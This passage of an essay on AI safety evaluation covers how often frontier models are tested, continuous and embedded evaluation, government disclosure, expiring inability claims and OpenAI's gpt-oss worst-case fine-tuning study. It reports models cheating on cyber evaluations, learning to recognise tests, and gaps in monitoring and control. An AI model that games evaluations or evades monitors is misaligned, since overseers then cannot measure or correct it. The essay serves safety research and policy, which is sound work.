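| OpenAI: stage reviews | Before each new stage | Event | Yes, before internal deployment starts |
| California's SB 53 | Summary every quarter | Date | Yes |
| EU code of practice, as Blockport describes OpenAI's commitment | At least every 6 months, and after changes that raise the risk | Date and event | Disputed for models used only internally |

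Anthropic's earlier policies tried to tie testing to progress as well as to dates, calling for new tests after a certain growth in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) or after several months' worth of fine-tuning. Under the effective compute rule, a company that moves faster has to test more often. But a focused effort on one skill may use too little computing power to trigger a test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* noted in April 2025 that a developer can sometimes improve a model without a major new training run. The fine-tuning rule has a different weakness, because thousands of agents might get much more done in a month than the people whose pace the rule was based on.

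In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. This was reasonable at the time, because some of the tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. But the change also doubled the largest term in the timing condition. The earlier policy had included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for growth between tests. Anthropic conceded that it couldn't predict such buffers with confidence using its methods, and that it might need quantitative predictions in future if progress became less smooth.

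### How much changes between two checks

The length of software tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of $2^{m/4}$ in $m$ months:

| Time between checks | Growth | A two-hour limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 2.4 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3.4 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 5.7 hours |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 16 hours |

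The length of task the model can manage nearly doubles in the 118 days of the example. If a dangerous task is three times as long as anything the model can manage on the day of a test, that seemingly comfortable safety margin would last about six months on this trend.

The trend of 19% a month describes improvement across successive models, each of which usually has different training data, a better training method or more computing power. A single model stays about as capable as it was if its developer doesn't change its weights or tools, and the best available score jumps when its successor arrives. Two checks six months apart may therefore fall on either side of one large jump or several.

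An internal effort focused on one skill might go much faster than the trend, because the company can devote its copies to that skill instead of spreading their work over everything customers want. Or it might hardly progress at all, if the model needs a better first training run before it can learn the skill. The trend also measures the length of software tasks, which has no fixed relation to the level of danger. On a long network attack, for instance, a small gain in reliability can double the success rate. The 1.7-fold figure is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a company could achieve in three months.

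Another disadvantage of checks before public release is that the company may already have used the model for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for its own work during the later stages of training. Six months is enough time for two consecutive three-month efforts.

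### How long testing and response take

Outside evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before its release. In July 2026 Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said this had shrunk to as little as five days, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. This is one evaluator's account, but in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, other testers also described getting days instead of weeks.

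A shorter evaluation reduces $E$, which should help, but it also makes the test more likely to miss something. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, took 42.6 hours. Five weeks is enough time for 19 such runs one after another, while five days is enough for two. Testers could run many at once if they had enough access, but Axios reports that they often share a single connection to the model, with usage limits. AISI's staff also needed two weeks to improve the tools around one model, which is longer than a five-day evaluation allows.

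Missing a dangerous model delays its detection by much more than a few extra days of testing would. Suppose each audit has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model, and after a miss the company has to wait another 90 days for its next chance. Misses then add about 39 days on average, which is more than the 30 days the company saved by cutting testing from five weeks to five days.

Good tests are also becoming harder to build. A client asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber test, one based on serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid for it against the Russian and North Korean governments. Evaluators also have to check whether a good score is genuine. According to Axios, AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the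 time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs.

OpenAI took 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September, to go from suspecting that Astra was at the Critical level to ruling that it was. But it didn't wait for the ruling to act. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it had made the preliminary finding. A company that acts on a suspicion in this way can leave most of the evaluation time out of the total, but it will also respond to more false alarms.

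If the response is only to stop the activity, it can take about an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system raising a concern. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the monitoring systems check for behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft, so a model that was learning to attack networks in an approved training run might never trigger an alert.

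Making it safe to continue takes longer. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Afterward, its largest planned run was still on hold and many other jobs were waiting to move to safer systems. The two weeks in the example are realistic only if the company has prepared its safeguards in advance. In their recommendations on automated AI development, Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They expected protecting a model's software from the most capable attackers to take years.

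### Testing all the time

If scheduled audits are too slow, an alternative is to test internal versions of a model continuously. Clymer and colleagues suggest that internal models should go through evaluations like those already done before release. Charnock and colleagues propose a more modest default, in which developers report scores on AI research tasks after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This would work well for large updates, but many small improvements could add up to a dangerous one within 90 days without requiring a report, unless somebody decided that one of them was major.

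Daily testing for cyberattack skills looks affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price ten runs a day would cost about $610,000 a year. The median run took 15.4 hours, so most results would arrive within a day. If the company then took a day to pause training, the total would fall from 118 days to about three, which is more than three weeks shorter than a learning time of 28 days. OpenAI already has automated tests that it can run more often, and it uses slower expert studies alongside them.

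False alarms would be the main practical problem. If a daily test gave a false alarm on 5% of days and each alarm led to a two-week pause, the company would work for about 20 days between pauses and be paused for roughly 40% of the time. Managers would soon be tempted to raise the threshold for an alarm or ignore the test. It seems better to respond to each alarm with a short pause and a quick expert check, and to keep the long pause for alarms that the check does not rule out.

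Tests also become less useful when repeated often. Developers who see the scores every day may start to choose training methods that raise them, and former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are learning to recognise evaluations. Biology skills are harder to test often, because experts have to grade much of the work and experiments can take weeks. A written knowledge test is easy to run daily, but the leading models already do well on such tests, so it would give little warning that they were gaining the skills they still lack.

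Testers also need to use the same tools as the company's own agents, or they may underestimate what the model can do inside the company. They can only test versions that somebody submits. A secret effort would produce weights that never appeared on the list, so the company would have to find it by watching how its chips are used. Anthropic's policy includes a plan for this, called "eyes on everything", to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from people and from models.

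### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company don't have to wait for a release. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators with inside access can find things that a short test from outside would miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An embedded evaluator could also see plans for training runs, which give earlier warning than any test of the finished model. In the timing condition, detection would then come at the start of the effort rather than when the model reaches a warning level.

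Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing should move into the training period because release is no longer the important barrier. In a post that Axios quotes, he says a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". The Hugging Face incident supports his argument, since it happened during a test before release. It also shows that embedded evaluators need secure places to run their own tests.

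The main weakness of embedded evaluators is that they may not be independent. Chan told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This pressure could be even stronger for an evaluator who depends on the company for a desk, a login and permission to publish. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment. Anthropic's rules for the reviewers of its Risk Reports offer some protection, because they bar reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in Anthropic and allow them to publish concerns about its conduct. But the rules give reviewers 30 days to comment and no power to stop a training run. Embedded evaluators would shorten the response time only if they could order a pause themselves or go straight to someone who can.

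### Telling governments quickly

Governments can't prepare for a skill they don't know about. Clymer and colleagues want developers to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. In 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before release and had no way to track internal ones. SB 53's quarterly summaries improve on this, but a model could learn a skill and use it between two summaries.

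Early disclosure would be especially useful when a model learns to carry out cyberattacks. Open models have been four to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, so governments and companies would have about that long to repair important systems before anyone could download a model with similar skills. If they first learned of the skill from a quarterly summary, up to three of those months might already have passed.

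Developers have some good reasons to limit what they disclose. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of internal models can reveal a company's research strategy, help attackers evade its safeguards, or push competitors to speed up their own research. They propose that developers publish short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would answer most of the objections, since a government can warn hospitals and power companies about what a model can do without knowing how the company trained it.

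Disclosure improves safety only if someone acts on it. A government that learns about a dangerous model on the first day may still need weeks to understand the evidence and decide what to do, and it may lack the authority to act. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest new legal powers that would let governments intervene quickly where safety clearly requires it.

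## Can a claim of inability allow for fast learning?

A developer could try to rescue the inability argument by claiming that a model couldn't gain a dangerous skill within a stated time, even if someone tried to teach it, instead of claiming that it lacks the skill today. This claim can fit in a safety case because the case only has to cover a system "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the context can include a date and a limit on further training. The most direct way to test the claim is to try to teach the model the skill in a secure setting and see how far it gets.

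### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a language model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI can't stop people from training a downloaded model further, so testing only the release version would have missed much of the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore played the part of an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model of this quality from scratch.

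The researchers started from an almost finished version of the larger gpt-oss model and made one version that no longer refused dangerous requests. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at cyber attack. For comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High in both areas. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The biology comparison also included three open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

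The biology training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long written questions about biological threats, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. But it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data to address that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of their four biology tests and did worse on the others. It generally scored higher than the other open models, though often only slightly. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

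Training on 264 capture-the-flag exercises did little for the model's cyber skills. Its improvement on unseen professional-level exercises was so small that it could be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, rather than from problems with security itself. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more security exercises added little, because the model had already had extensive general training for this kind of work.

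Extra attempts did little to make up for a lack of skill. In a multiple-choice biology test, having many copies answer the same question and taking the most common answer did not improve results. In the professional cyber exercises, the model would have needed an estimated 367 attempts at each one to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of the target, but needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live network.

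According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even when trained with OpenAI's own training software.

### How far the result reaches

Earlier in 2025, Painter had warned that developers easily slip from showing an upper limit on a model's ability into merely exploring what it can do. The gpt-oss study does aim to show an upper limit, and it is a much better basis for a safety claim than a test of the released version alone. It gives a rough bound on what one skilled team could get one model to do on one budget.

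Even that bound is uncertain, because Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as small and incomplete and their tools as basic. They also left open whether restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training would have helped. It may not have helped much, since gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini on biology tests after training on about half as much biology text.

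The bound doesn't cover what thousands of capable agents could do with more time. A seven-figure budget is small for a leading developer's internal effort. At the earlier estimate of $22.50 per agent-hour, running 3,600 agents would cost a million dollars in about 12 hours and ten million in about five days. Also, people designed the training for gpt-oss, whereas a company in 2026 could have its agents try hundreds of training methods. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of the study because gpt-oss was far below High in that area and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change this. That was reasonable for gpt-oss, but a developer whose models already do much of its research needs to include self-improvement.

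We also can't infer much about later models from the cyber result. General weaknesses held gpt-oss back, and fifteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range on every attempt. A model without those weaknesses might have learned far more from the same 264 exercises, so a developer would have to repeat the study for each new model.

The best evidence of whether a $100 million effort could teach a model dangerous skills would come from carrying out that effort. This would be expensive, and if it succeeded, the company would own the dangerous weights it had hoped to rule out. A smaller trial is cheaper and safer but requires extrapolation. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, forecasts have been highly reliable only up to about twice the computation already used. A trial with half of the permitted computing power might therefore support a claim about the full amount, but a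 trial with a hundredth would support very little.

### A claim with an expiry date

A developer that had run such a trial might write:

> From 1 March to 12 April, nobody could train this model to succeed in more than 30% of attempts at our hardest practice network, using at most 5% of the computing power used in its original training. In a four-week trial with half that allowance, the best version succeeded in 10% of attempts.

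Let $S$ be the best score in the trial, $T$ the threshold, and $G$ the most that the model could still gain before the claim expires, within the allowance. The claim is true only if

$$G < T - S.$$

The right-hand side is the safety margin, here 20 percentage points. Each term in the claim needs more care than it seems to.

A claim of inability that covers only "this model" is too narrow, because in most of the experiments on automated training, the agents taught a different model, usually a small one. The claim should cover any model that the company's agents could train, along with the tools and notes they have built up. It stops being valid as soon as there is a stronger successor, even if it was meant to hold until a later date.

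The computing allowance has to include failed experiments and the computing used to run the agents. Otherwise, the company could put most of its effort into finding a good method and count only the last training run. The allowance also has to account for better algorithms, which can achieve more with the same chips.

The dates are a problem because the trial takes four weeks. If the company kept improving the model for other purposes during those weeks, the trial's results would apply to an outdated version on the day the claim begins. Six weeks is also much shorter than a quarterly audit interval, so the company would have to renew the claim between audits or stop using the model when the claim expires.

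A threshold based on complete successes can make the margin look wider than it is. If the practice network is a 32-step attack like the one AISI uses, a model only has to raise its reliability at each step from about 93.1% to 96.3% for its rate of complete success to go from 10% to 30%.

### Why the margin is hard to set

If the training method stays the same, the developer can estimate $G$ reasonably well. Suppose each doubling of computation adds five points. The trial used half of the allowance, so one doubling remains. The model should therefore gain about five more points, which makes a margin of 20 points look generous.

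The agents might also improve the training method, so that the computation needed for the same result halves every two weeks. Three halvings in six weeks would add another 15 points, bringing the total gain to 20 points, which leaves no margin.

If each improvement also speeds up the search for the next one, the guess breaks down completely. Say the first halving takes two weeks, the second one week, the third half a week, and so on. Then

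$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ weeks},$$

and the arithmetic allows any number of halvings before the claim expires. Real research would run short of chips or new ideas long before that. But nobody knows how long before, so a developer can't say what margin would be enough.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up research help a little in estimating how long a claim of inability will hold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. At that rate, a claim that would have held for twelve weeks at the old pace would hold for between four and nine. A careful developer would assume four weeks. Even that could be too long, because a focused effort could easily improve one dangerous skill faster than the company's models improve in general.

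In their paper on automated AI development, Clymer and colleagues define a threshold beyond which any such margin would be very hard to defend. A model crosses it if agents can quickly bring themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic abilities, for example within a year. They must do so with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with general technical skills. Catastrophic abilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

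Clymer and colleagues distinguish the threshold for rapid improvement from a threshold for automated research, which a company reaches when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. A model could reach the automated research threshold but never the one for rapid improvement if fast and cheap progress through software alone turns out to be impossible. They call their accounts of how such progress might happen speculative, and they are highly uncertain whether it will.

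This definition has much the same terms as the six-week claim, but far looser numbers. A year and a hundred times the computation of a leading training run is a very large allowance for learning to attack networks, so a model well short of this threshold could still prove the claim false. The definition also includes human help, which the claim leaves out. A company making a claim about its own models should probably assume that all of its experts might help.

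### Limits on chips and training runs

If a developer can't forecast the result of a large effort, it has to keep the effort small. The "at most 5%" in the sample claim is then a promise about the company's conduct, and the claim holds only if somebody enforces it. In the analogy of the robber and the diamond, the diamond is safe partly because the infant can't walk and partly because nobody may teach it to, and the second reason is an argument from control.

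Clymer and colleagues suggest limiting the computing power for experiments, among other measures. Requiring approval for training runs works in a similar way, because a model can't learn from a run that nobody has approved. For example, Astra couldn't learn from the jobs that OpenAI kept paused in August 2026 while it moved its research to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

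According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build successors. Its CEO, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and says the wait may grow. If learning a skill depends on a better successor, the wait adds to the learning time, so a 28-day effort would take 42 days under Anthropic's rule and 88 to 118 under Amodei's recommendation. But the rule as reported doesn't obviously slow copies of an older model that are practising a skill themselves.

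These limits work only on people who follow the rules. If an employee or a model is willing to break them, the claim of inability holds only if the company's security can prevent it.

### From inability to safeguards

Painter expected developers to run out of arguments that their models lack dangerous skills. METR had spent months writing AI research tasks that would take a researcher at a top company about eight hours, and language models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He expected safety cases to rely instead on internal controls, monitoring and alignment, and thought this would be difficult. He also suggested that for AI research, a safety framework could replace test scores as triggers with incident reports or measures of how much a company uses its models. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads could be one such trigger.

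OpenAI has since moved in the direction Painter described. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as the goal but says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

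According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, so the case it makes relies mainly on safeguards. A second member of the team writes a report arguing against the case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

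The check comes at a useful time because, before a run continues, reviewers can still ask what the model is about to learn. A developer could also forecast which dangerous skills the run might teach and compare the forecast with the results afterwards. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Agents that build tools and leave notes for each other during ordinary work could become more capable without any new training run.

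Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will make strong enough safety cases. The high-assurance case he has in mind would show that a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is very low, perhaps under 0.25%. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, he gives it less than a 20% chance of making such a case. The case would require security that holds against the most capable states and strong evidence that the model isn't secretly working against its developer. He also doesn't expect companies to stop and wait, because the wait could last years and they could lose their place among the leaders. He thinks a relatively responsible company probably shouldn't stop alone, since it could do more good by continuing to compete.

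Companies have since shown some willingness to wait. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. But a delay of weeks is much easier to accept than one of years, and the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended suggests Greenblatt is right about the pressure. OpenAI complains of the same pressure. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common limits, under which all developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

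Greenblatt objects to a much more ambitious argument than an inability claim that covers one skill for six weeks. But if he is right, the safeguards meant to replace inability arguments may not be good enough in time, which is a reason to keep using narrow inability claims wherever the evidence still supports them.

### Where slow experiments help

The best candidates are skills that a model can gain only through slow physical work. In the earlier example, a laboratory project needs twenty rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the last and includes nine days of growing time, so the model could complete only four rounds in six weeks. The developer could state its margin in rounds instead of points, and the claim would fail only if the model learned in four rounds what should take twenty. Better planning could reduce the number of rounds, but biologists can probably judge whether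 a fivefold reduction is plausible more easily than anyone can forecast a test score.

The gpt-oss study offers weak support for this view. Even after targeted training, the model fell furthest short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. But this was a written test, and by late 2025 the leading models were far better than experts at a similar kind of troubleshooting. A claim that a model lacks laboratory skill holds up for longer because practising that skill means waiting for experiments, and a written test involves no such wait.

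The claim also has to be about a skill that takes experiments to learn. A model that can't master laboratory work in six weeks might still learn within days to give better advice to a team that already has a laboratory. The developer would need to cover that danger with a separate claim that expires much sooner, or with safeguards that don't depend on inability. If a focused effort could teach a model to break into hardened practice networks in as little as three weeks, a careful developer couldn't sign a six-week claim about cyber attacks without a strict limit on computing power.
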